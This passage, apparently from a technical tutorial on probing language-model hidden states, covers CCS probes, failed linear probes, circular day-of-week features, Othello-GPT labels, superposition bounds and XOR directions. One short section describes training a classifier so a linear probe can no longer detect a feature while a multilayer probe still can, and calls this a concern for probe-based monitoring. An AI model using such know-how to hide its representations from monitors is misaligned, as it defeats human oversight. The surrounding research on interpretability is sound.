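*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) examined contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes on datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. One CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did nearly as well as separate probes trained on each, so the method finds something that the datasets share. But untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This is partly because the evaluation tries both ways of assigning a probe's two outputs to "true" and "false" and keeps the higher accuracy, so the baseline should be above 50%.

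Roger then trained a series of CCS probes, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Twenty of them had similar accuracy on most datasets. On UnifiedQA, for instance, removing the first probe's direction lowered the next probe's accuracy only from 92% to 91%. But removing the difference between the mean embeddings of true and false texts reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy.

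Twenty perpendicular probes can all track the same property. If all true texts lay at (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), every coordinate would separate them perfectly and give identical predictions, even though the coordinate directions are perpendicular. One of the inventors of CCS made this point in a reply to Roger, arguing that the important test is whether the probes disagree about any text. The difference-in-means result even made the inventor more optimistic that there is only one truth-like property to find. This is a good objection, and comparing the twenty probes' predictions on varied text would show whether they track the same property.

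Roger also found that the probes often broke the rule that defines CCS, which is that exactly one of the two answers is true. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. On test data, CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that, because they confidently called both answers true or both false. The inventor of CCS replied that it is best seen as a way of sorting texts into two groups, so accuracy matters more than loss, and that difficult questions can always be added to the training data, since they need no labels. This defends CCS as a classifier, but it gives up much of the original reason to think that the two groups are "true" and "false", which was that the probes follow this rule.

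For GPT-J, the results depended heavily on how the text ended. Adding "That's right!" after the answer sharply reduced CCS's accuracy at the last layer, but not logistic regression's. CCS was less sensitive to such endings eight layers earlier.

Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like properties, so that a little extra information would identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, one for each group or character whose beliefs help to predict text, but nobody has counted them. Researchers can check a probe's answers to ordinary questions and discard the probe if it has found the opinion of a character such as Alice, but Burns and colleagues designed the method for questions that have no known answers to check against.

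CCS is still an easy way to generate candidates. Pairing texts that differ only in their answer controls for topic, length and style, which also helps supervised probes. Because CCS uses no labels, annotators' labeling mistakes can't affect the direction it finds. But each candidate needs the same tests as any other probe, on negated statements, misconceptions and prompts where a character is wrong. If correct labels are available for some easier questions, a supervised probe is the better starting point, since supervised probes were 12.5 points more accurate than CCS on average in the original experiments.

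## What a failed probe shows

Suppose a linear probe for irony scores 52% on passages from unseen books, where guessing gets 50%. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't represent irony, but at least four other explanations would produce the same score:

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is absent | All the checks below | Nothing raises the score |
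| It sits at another layer or token | Fit the same probe at every layer, on single tokens and on averages | One place does well, on data that played no part in choosing it |
| The data are too few | Refit on a quarter, a half and all of the training books | The score is still rising at the end |
| A flat boundary can't read it | Fit a multilayer probe, with a control task | The multilayer probe gains more on the real labels than on the control labels |
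| The label is badly framed | Divide the passages by some other property and fit a separate probe to each part | The separate probes succeed where the joint one fails |

The experiment may also be too weak to find anything. To test this, a researcher can add a fixed vector to the embedding of every ironic passage and lengthen that vector until the probe succeeds. The length required shows how strong a signal the original experiment could have missed.

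### What "absent" can mean

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if every text gets its own embedding, the embeddings hold everything that the text determines. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts do produce different hidden states under certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets those conditions. The claim "irony is absent at layer 12" can therefore only mean that probes of a stated kind, with a stated amount of data, did not beat their baselines there.

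A few properties really are absent, such as word order in an average of word vectors, or the class of a forty-first book in the random-books task. Researchers know this from how they made the vectors or the labels, and no probe score could have shown it.

### When a multilayer probe does better

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the term "probe gap" for a multilayer probe's accuracy minus that of a linear readout at the same layer, and treats a large gap as a sign of non-linear encoding. But the multilayer probe may itself be computing or memorising the answer, so a control is needed to test for this.

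*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a series of increasingly powerful decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state. It could read the answer in 61 cases. A rescaled version added one more, a multilayer probe added five, and no decoder worked for the last five. When the task was to name an object's colour, the multilayer probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Its score on control labels was at least as high, at 88% to 99%, so the colour score doesn't show that the probe succeeded. The five unreadable cases are also poor evidence that the hidden states lack the information, because adding a vector to those states could still steer the model on those tasks.

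When a linear probe scores low, non-linear encoding should not be the default explanation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the selectivity of multilayer and linear probes for grammatical endings and dictionary forms of words. In English, the multilayer probes were mostly about as selective as the linear ones or less so, and they were rarely more selective in Chinese, German, French and Russian. Turkish was an exception for several model families.

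A probe's result can also depend on exactly what it is trained to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would succeed. For one OpenAI model set to reason at length, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and the multilayer probe 0.76. When the target was the success rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome, long reasoning reduced the multilayer probe's performance more than the linear probe's.

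### Sign and size on one axis

Linear probes can miss a property that a layer encodes. A clear example comes from a small text classifier built as a puzzle for people learning interpretability. The classifier detects eight independent properties of a short text, such as whether the text mentions food or a country, each with about 95% accuracy or better. On a hidden layer of 64 numbers, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties, but only 0.487 for whether the text mentions a country. A multilayer probe for that property reached 0.987.

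The classifier uses one axis for both food and countries. The sign of the coordinate shows whether the text mentions food, and its size shows whether the text mentions a country. With invented values for the coordinate c, the scheme looks like this:

| Text mentions | c | c² | 5 − c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no country | 3 | 9 | −4 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A country, no food | −1 | 1 | 4 |
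| Neither | −3 | 9 | −4 |

A linear probe detects food perfectly from the sign of c. For countries, the average of c is zero whether or not a country is present, and if the four groups are equally large, logistic regression gives c a weight of zero. This is partly a limit of the fitting method. A threshold at c = −2 would classify three of the four groups correctly, but logistic regression doesn't minimize the number of errors. With c² as an input, a linear probe separates the classes completely. In the real classifier, the squared coordinate on the food axis predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976.

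Dividing the texts by whether they mention food also reveals the scheme. Among texts that mention food, c is 1 if the text also mentions a country and 3 if it doesn't, so a linear probe can tell the two apart. A linear probe also works on the other texts, but with its weights reversed. A researcher who knows to divide the texts by food can therefore find the country signal without a multilayer probe.

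The puzzle shows that a network can store a property this way, but not how often ordinary language models do. A second experiment was more worrying for anyone who monitors models with linear probes. The experimenter trained a new classifier, penalizing it whenever a linear probe could detect countries. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.519, but a multilayer probe still reached 0.974, and the classifier still detected countries with 95% accuracy.

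### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of each result. The months also formed a circle in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which changes the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

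If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day n on a circle of radius 1 lies at

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). A linear probe that receives only these two coordinates can answer some questions about the day but not others:

- It can name the day. If each day's weights are its own coordinates, its score is the cosine of the angle between that day and the input, which is highest for the correct day.
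- It can detect the weekend, or any other run of consecutive days, because one straight line cuts them off from the rest.
- It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the line from Monday to Wednesday crosses the line from Tuesday to Thursday. By Cover's formula, a straight line can produce only 44 of the 128 yes-or-no labellings of seven days.
- It can't recover the day's number. For days numbered 1 to 7, the best weighted sum gives 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday, and explains 66% of the variance.

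A real probe receives the whole hidden state, so it may succeed at the last two tasks if the days also differ in other dimensions.

A probe that names the day of the week with perfect accuracy doesn't show that the days lie on a circle, since seven randomly scattered points could give the same score. Engels and colleagues therefore trained a "circular probe" with two linear outputs, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The circle is linearly readable in this sense, and they describe it as multi-dimensional but contained in a linear subspace. They gave the probe only the top five principal components to avoid overfitting, but five dimensions are still enough to fit seven points to a circle fairly well in almost any order. The days also formed a circle in the top two components at many layers, which is stronger evidence because finding those components requires no labels. In Mistral, "very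 early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday, as one would expect if positions between the days are meaningful.

Replacing the position on the circle changed how Mistral and Llama 3 8B completed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". But the models may not calculate by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) proposes that Llama turns the day into a number, adds in base 10, and converts the sum back into a day.

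### The Othello board

In the Othello case, the linear probes failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's lowest error at any layer. Its last row comes from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

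| Probe | Labels | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Multilayer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | – |

Li and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that the model represents the board non-linearly. This was reasonable, because the multilayer probe did badly on an untrained model, so it was not simply computing the board from the moves. Changing the hidden states according to that probe also changed the model's moves as expected.

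The linear probe's error is close to that of a probe that detects only empty squares. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. Reporting the error for each class would have shown that the probe was failing on colour, and might have led someone to question the colour label sooner.

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes finding a neuron that seemed to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. This suggested that the model keeps track of whose disc is on a square, because it predicts the moves of both players. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when

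m × t = 1

A linear probe can read m, but over a whole game m alone barely predicts colour, because black discs have m = 1 on Black's turns and m = −1 on White's. Nanda reports that a linear probe trained only on odd moves was nearly perfect on them, and worked reasonably well on even moves once its output was flipped. This is the same pattern as with food and countries. Nanda suspects that the multilayer probe had learned to combine m and t. If so, the non-linearity was in the probe and its label rather than in the model's representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment with the new labels and found errors between 9.2% at the first layer and 0.5% at the last.

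No general procedure finds the right label. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model, and give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be what the model needs. Researchers can detect a bad label by dividing the data by variables such as whose turn it is, but they have to think of the variable first.

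Even the successful probes missed something. They consist of 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions share parts. Their probe has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and turns the hidden state h into a matrix B(h) by a linear map. The score for a square and a label is

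score = rᵀ B(h) f

For any given square and label, this is still a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so the new probe is no more powerful than the old ones. It only forces the 192 sets of weights to share components. Using 52 numbers per square and two per label, it was 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. Compressing the separate probes to the same size reduced their accuracy to 85%.

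The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The share was much lower when the same kind of probe was trained on random encodings of the same positions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself builds the board from separate parts for squares and colours.

### More features than dimensions

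A linear probe may also fail to detect a property reliably even when the model stores it along its own direction. This can happen in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must overlap, so a probe for one feature picks up interference from others.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a network that stores two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Both features are usually zero and otherwise positive. A decoder that replaces negative values of h with zero recovers f₁ except when both features are active, which rarely happens. The best linear estimate of f₁ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. A yes-or-no probe has an easier task, because a threshold just above zero detects f₁ almost every time.

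Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the embedding is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Linear accessibility means that every feature i also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x is close to zᵢ. The probe's output is

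bᵢ·x = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + z_m(bᵢ·a_m)

so bᵢ·aᵢ should be near 1 and the other products near 0. The feature directions themselves can overlap. If "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". With many more features than dimensions, such exact cancellation is no longer possible for all of them.

Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. Up to constant factors, which depend on the permitted error in the linear case, the requirements are:

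- **With a suitable non-linear decoder:** k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.
- **With linear probes:** at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary, and k² log m are enough.

The k² factor comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. To keep the total below ε with k active features, each may contribute at most about ε/k. Random directions have overlaps that small when d is about (log m)/(ε/k)², or k² log m/ε². Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear decoding and quadruples them for linear decoding. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for yes-or-no features with a threshold, so passing the score through a logistic function does not avoid it. The bound does not cover multilayer probes.

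So a failed linear probe does not rule out linear storage. But superposition is a poor explanation for a score near 50%. The lower bound applies when linear probes must read every feature correctly in every permitted combination, whereas a researcher usually tests one feature on typical texts. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that when features have random directions, about k log m dimensions are enough with high probability for any fixed set of k active features out of m. With 100,000 features, ten of them active, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, the construction by Garg and colleagues uses about 22,000 dimensions to cover every combination, while Vompa's formula gives about 1,300 for one combination without noise.

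Interference should therefore usually lower a probe's score without reducing it to chance, and should lower it most when many features are active or overlapping features occur together. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a boundary that is flat in the space of concepts may not stay flat when the network compresses those concepts into fewer dimensions. They argue that linear probes can then fail on new combinations of concepts. A researcher who suspects superposition can compare the probe's score on familiar combinations with its score on unusual ones, such as irony in a cookery book.

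## Whether a readable property organises the space

A linear probe can succeed on a label that the model has no apparent reason to represent. A 2024 experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, the one whose leaky split produced scores far below chance, looked for such labels. It used statements about where cities are, together with their negations. The experimenter put "Alice:" before half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" before the rest, then trained linear probes on the hidden state after layer 14 at each text's final full stop.

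One of the labels was the exclusive or (XOR) of two facts, which is true when exactly one of them holds:

| Text | Starts with "Alice" | Contains "not" | XOR | Either or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: Calgary is in Canada | No | No | No | No |
| Alice: Bangkok is in Thailand | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bob: Shanghai is not in Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice: Turin is not in Italy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

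If the hidden state had one direction for "Alice", another for "not" and nothing else, the four groups would lie at the corners of a rectangle. XOR gives diagonally opposite corners the same label, so no flat boundary could separate the two labels. A linear probe could do no better than the last column, which matches XOR in three of the four groups, or 75% of the time. On LLaMA-2-13B, however, the XOR probe was perfectly or almost perfectly accurate. The experimenter found the same for every pair of features tried, including one pair based on whether random text ended in "true" or "false", followed by "banana" or "shed".

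The leaky split is unlikely to have helped the probe. A statement and its negation start with the same name and differ in "not", so they have opposite XOR labels, and a probe that matched a test statement to its partner in the training data would have predicted the wrong label. The probe also didn't depend on the direction for "not". After the experimenter subtracted the mean of the negated statements from each negated statement, and the mean of the plain statements from each plain one, no linear probe could detect "not", but XOR was still readable.

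Training seems to matter. The experimenter shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model had learned but keeps their overall spread. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, because a token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. However, the XOR probe no longer beat 75%.

### Why strong XOR directions would ruin transfer

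The result is puzzling because, if models represented XORs as strongly as ordinary features, probes should hardly ever work on a new kind of text. Let a be the property that a probe is supposed to detect and b an unrelated one, each written as 1 or −1. Their product ab is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so it holds the XOR. Suppose each of the three has its own direction, all perpendicular and of length 1, and that the XOR has amplitude s:

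x = a·v_a + b·v_b + s·ab·v_x

In the training data b is always −1, so ab is the same as −a, and the embeddings are

x = a·(v_a − s·v_x) − v_b

The probe can't tell a from its XOR with b, because in these texts one is always the reverse of the other. A penalised probe uses both, in proportion to how far each moves the embedding, so its weights point along v_a − s·v_x. Apart from a constant that the probe can remove, its scores are:

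- in training, where b = −1: a × (1 + s²)
- on new texts, where b = 1: a × (1 − s²)

If the XOR is as strong as the property itself, s is 1 and the score on new texts is zero whatever the value of a. Each prediction then depends only on noise, and accuracy is 50%. Because the property b never varied in training, it had no correlation with the label, and the usual check for confounded properties would not have found it.

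With an XOR of half the amplitude, the result is much milder. The score falls from 1.25 in training to 0.75 on new texts but keeps the right sign. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, accuracy falls from 98.7% to 91.0%. A probe trained on texts with both values of b would put all its weight on v_a and be 97.7% accurate on texts with either value.

However, new texts usually differ from the training texts in more than one way. If *K* unrelated properties all change, and the XOR of each with *a* has amplitude *s*, the score becomes *a* × (1 − *K*·*s*²). If *s* is 0.5, four changes reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%, and a fifth makes it worse than chance.

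In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR directions seem weaker than those of the features they combine. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, whereas their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Truth probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones, but the association between cities and countries could explain this without XORs.

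### Where the XOR could come from

The model may compute some XORs because they are useful. In the earlier table of statements about Paris, truth was itself an XOR, because a statement is true if it links a city with its own country or contains "not", but not both. A model that handles negation therefore has to combine "not" with other features. One suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations because they have little information about what the rest of the text will require, and later layers select the useful ones. If so, training a model to be sparse should remove most of the XORs, but nobody in the original discussion had tested this.

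They could also be a side effect. Suppose the model writes the property a slightly differently when b is present. An attention head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so a head that collects information from both "Alice" and "not" will give each of them less when both occur. If the direction for a is v_a + δ when b = 1 and v_a − δ when b = −1, the embedding contains

a·(v_a + b·δ) = a·v_a + ab·δ

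The second term is an XOR direction, although no part of the model is dedicated to computing XOR. Any consistent interference between two features produces such a direction, and δ is small if the interference is slight. This account fits the weak XOR directions in LLaMA-2-13B better than the hypothesis that the model needs them.

Even random layers can produce combinations of features, which complicates the evidence from the shuffled network. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, provided only a few inputs are active at once. With inputs written as 0 or 1, XOR follows immediately, because

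XOR = A + B − 2 × (A AND B)

Their readout adds the outputs of neurons whose connections to A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose connections have different signs. Suppose the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and each neuron outputs zero for any negative input. If only A is active, the average output is 0.40 in both groups, so the difference is zero. If both are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The averages are then 0.80 and 0.33, and the difference of 0.47 detects the AND.

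The shuffled LLaMA is very wide, yet XOR was not readable from it. The theorem covers a single layer that receives a few clean inputs, whereas in the shuffled model the traces of "Alice" and "not" reach the full stop through many random layers, mixed with everything else in the sentence. Another researcher ran a small simulation that passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random layers, and XOR was readable afterwards only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained models often store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

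Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer network to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. The network settled on a dense arrangement in which every neuron contributes to every output. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes, depending on whether each input raises or lowers them. With approximate outputs for each class, the simplest readouts are:

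| Inputs active | A: both raise | B1: only the first raises | B2: only the second raises | C: both lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

- **AND:** 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- **XOR:** 6.7B1 + 6.7B2 − 13.3C
- **First input alone:** 4A + 2.7B1 − 4B2 − 2.7C

All three can be read exactly, but the sum of squared weights for XOR is nearly six times that for a single input, or about four times if the readout also has a constant. An L2 penalty therefore makes a probe more likely to learn the single input when both would fit the training data. This plausibly explains why probes transfer reasonably well even though XORs are readable.

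The experimenter favoured another explanation, in which the model has many useful features that each correlate slightly with the AND of two others, and a probe adds them up. But the near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with almost no noise, and the experimenter was not satisfied with this account either.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In a preliminary experiment on an unnamed internal model, one researcher used 100,000 Amazon reviews marked "Alice" or "Bob". The name and the sentiment could each be read with more than 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%, which is no better than the baseline. On Pythia-70m, a very small model, others found scores above 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. A model can't have strong, separate directions for every combination of features. Thirteen features and all the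 XORs among them would need 8,191 directions, more than the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B. Some XORs are readable in some models, but it isn't known how many.

The most useful consequence for probing studies is that a probe could comfortably beat a word-count baseline without any representation of truth. For example, when a review is followed by a sentence such as "The sentiment of this review is positive", one could predict quite well whether that sentence is correct by combining whether "great" occurs in the review with whether the last word is "positive". A linear classifier on word counts can't compute this combination, which is an XOR of two words, but a probe could read it from the hidden state. Adding products of word counts to the baseline tests for this.

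### Many arbitrary labels at once

Finding one readable label with no obvious use is a reason to test every possible label. Neuroscientists had already used this approach as a measurement. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct response and the reward for each image depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context changed without warning. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways.

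A few of these dichotomies mean something, such as the division by context or by reward. Most do not. Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each and took two measurements:

- **Shattering dimensionality** is the classifier's average accuracy over all 35 dichotomies. It is high if a linear readout can produce almost any grouping of the conditions, and a related version counts the groupings that are readable.
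- **Cross-condition generalisation** is the accuracy for one dichotomy when the classifier trains on some of the conditions and is tested on others. For example, it learns to recognise the context from rewarded trials only and is then tested on unrewarded ones.

An ordinary test holds back some trials from every condition, so it doesn't require the second kind of generalisation. The model of XOR directions above shows how the two measurements come apart. Its four groups of embeddings can form three dichotomies, namely a, b and their XOR. With the same noise as before, a logistic probe would score:

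| XOR amplitude s | a or b | XOR | Average of all three | a, trained at b = −1 and tested at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 93.2% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50.0% |

In the first row, the XOR probe scores 50% because logistic regression sets its weights to zero when the four groups are equally large. The groups form a flat square at s = 0 and a regular tetrahedron at s = 1. In the tetrahedron, all groups are equally far apart, so the label a is no more natural than the XOR. Raising s makes more labels readable, but each transfers less well.

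Shattering dimensionality is generally higher when the points span more dimensions, as Cover's theorem implies. In seven or more dimensions, a linear classifier can divide eight points in general position into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways. If the eight points instead lie at the corners of a cube, with one axis for each of three meaningful variables, the classifier can make only seven of the 35 divisions, which correspond to the three variables and four majority votes among them.

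Transfer rewards orderly arrangement, because it requires the step from one class to the other to point the same way in every condition. Bernardi and colleagues measure this with a parallelism score, the cosine of the angle between the steps. In the model above, the step for a is along v_a − s·v_x when b = −1 and along v_a + s·v_x when b = 1, so the cosine is

(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

This is 1 for the square, 0.6 for s = 0.5 and 0 for the tetrahedron. The s = 0.5 case matters most in practice because it shows that every label can be readable in a space while the meaningful ones still transfer. Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of such compromises in simulations.

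The recordings looked like this middle case. Nearly all 35 dichotomies were readable, with an average accuracy of 0.70 to 0.75 before the image appeared and about 0.88 afterwards, but only a few generalised to new conditions. An ordinary decoding score could not have distinguished two results from prefrontal cortex that differed in generalisation. After the image appeared, a classifier could read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but it did no better than chance on new conditions. Just before the image appeared, the context was about as readable from another prefrontal area, and accuracy on new conditions was about 80%.

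The result was even clearer in a small neural network, because its task was known. It was trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as greater than 4 or not. All 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four were readable in its last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two splits it had been trained on generalised significantly better than in a random arrangement. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar effect in animals. Early in training, neurons that responded to the context with one set of stimuli tended not to do so with another (a correlation of −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

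Bernardi and colleagues also link transfer to behaviour. When the monkeys made errors, generalisation for context dropped significantly in all three brain areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in one prefrontal area the two drops were almost the same size, 0.069 for generalisation and 0.063 for decoding. Only the first was significant, because the second had three times the uncertainty.

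The transfer tests for truth probes were measurements of this second kind, each for a single property. Arbitrary dichotomies provide a baseline for such tests. Suppose half of the 20 novels and half of the 20 other books in the running example are from the nineteenth century, and the rest are modern. A researcher can train a fiction probe on the old books and test it on the modern ones, then do the same for many random divisions of the books, balanced within each period. The random divisions will average 50% accuracy, and their spread shows how well a meaningless division can transfer by luck. If the fiction probe scores well above all of them, old and modern novels share something that the other books lack.

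Language models can also separate classes better in their embeddings than in their answers. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) gave models five solved examples of a sentiment task and measured manifold capacity, the graded measure of separability described earlier, at the last token. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the examples chosen, but capacity hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had higher capacity than runs with a plain instruction, although the instruction produced more accurate answers. Solved examples of one task also made the categories of unrelated tasks easier to separate in the input sentence's tokens. Well-separated classes therefore do not guarantee that the model is performing that classification.

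### Why random features allow a linear readout

The random layers of Hänni and colleagues are a special case of a more general result, which Kutluozen and colleagues use to argue that a good linear probe is weak evidence about how a space is arranged. A random feature is a function of the input with randomly drawn parameters, such as the output of one neuron in an untrained network. Write it as ψ(x; r), where r stands for the random parameters. Many properties z(x) can be written as an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient β(r):

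z(x) = average over r of β(r) · ψ(x; r)

A network's d random features are a sample. If we multiply each feature by its coefficient and average the results, this sample average approaches the true average as d grows, for the same reason that a larger opinion poll is more accurate. The sample average is a weighted sum of the network's features, so it is a linear readout of z.

If no feature exceeds K in size and the root mean square of the coefficients is at most R, the expected squared error is at most

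K²R² / d

With K = 1 and R = 10, the error is at most 0.13 for 768 features and 0.01 for 10,000. For a property with a variance of 1, an error of 0.13 means that a linear readout can explain at least 87% of the variance on average over random, untrained networks. For k properties together, Kutluozen and colleagues show that the total error can be below ε with probability 1 − δ once the number of features, d, reaches kK²R²/(εδ).

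The argument is limited by R, which is large for properties that depend on the input in a complicated way. A probe may need only a few hundred random features to locate a shape in a picture, but it might need more than any computer could hold to detect irony. The theorem shows that good weights exist, but a researcher still needs enough data to find them. The argument therefore implies that a high score for a simple property may reflect only the number of features, but it doesn't imply that every probe on a 768-dimensional space is meaningless.

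### Predicting the embedding from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the probe's prediction the other way as well. Their strict standard, which they call a linear world model, requires the embedding to be a linear function of the chosen properties plus a small, uncorrelated remainder. Reverse predictivity measures how close a space comes to this:

R²_rev = 1 − (variance of the embeddings left after predicting them linearly from the properties) / (total variance of the embeddings)

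Here the variance is summed over all the numbers in the embedding. To calculate the share that the properties explain, a researcher fits one linear regression for each number, with the properties as inputs, and tests the predictions on new examples. A share of 0.3 means that the properties account for 30% of the variance between embeddings.

A few properties can't account for everything, because r independent properties can move the embedding in at most r directions. The most variance that any r directions can hold is the variance of the first r principal components, so

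R²_rev ≤ C_r = (variance of the first r components) / (total variance)

Suppose a label is 1 for half of the passages and −1 for the rest, and the first of the 768 numbers in each embedding is exactly this label. It has a variance of 1. The other 767 numbers are unrelated to the label and have a total variance of 99. A linear probe is 100% accurate, and the label accounts for 1% of the variance. What this 1% means depends on how the other 99 units are spread out:

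| | Space 1: spread evenly | Space 2: 50 units in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse R² | 1% | 1% |
| Ceiling for one property | 1% | 50% |
| Share of the ceiling | 100% | 2% |

The label organises neither space. In Space 1 it still accounts for far more variation than any other single direction, because each of the other numbers has a variance of only 0.13. In Space 2 something else accounts for 50 times as much variation as the label.

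Their second measure, spectral concentration, captures this difference. It takes the first r principal components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and averages the share of each one's variance that the r properties can predict linearly. The score is 1 for Space 1, where the first component is the label, and 0 for Space 2. The rescaling gives these components equal weight however much variance they originally held, so the score measures only how well the properties predict them.

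The third measure is transfer, meaning that a probe trained on one kind of input should work on another in which the same properties vary, as in cross-condition generalisation. Kutluozen and colleagues present all three measures as necessary conditions, so a low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but a high score does not establish one.

Meaningless labels can also have a small reverse R², so a value such as 1% should be compared with the values for random labels. In the earlier example of 40 books with perpendicular centres, a probe could read any division into two classes of 20 almost perfectly. Each such division accounts for 1/39 of the variance between books and about 0.9% of the variance between passages. If the division into fiction and non-fiction accounted for 5% of the variance in a real space, and none of a thousand random divisions exceeded 2%, that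 would be good evidence that the distinction shapes the space more than an arbitrary grouping does.

### A simulation with known factors

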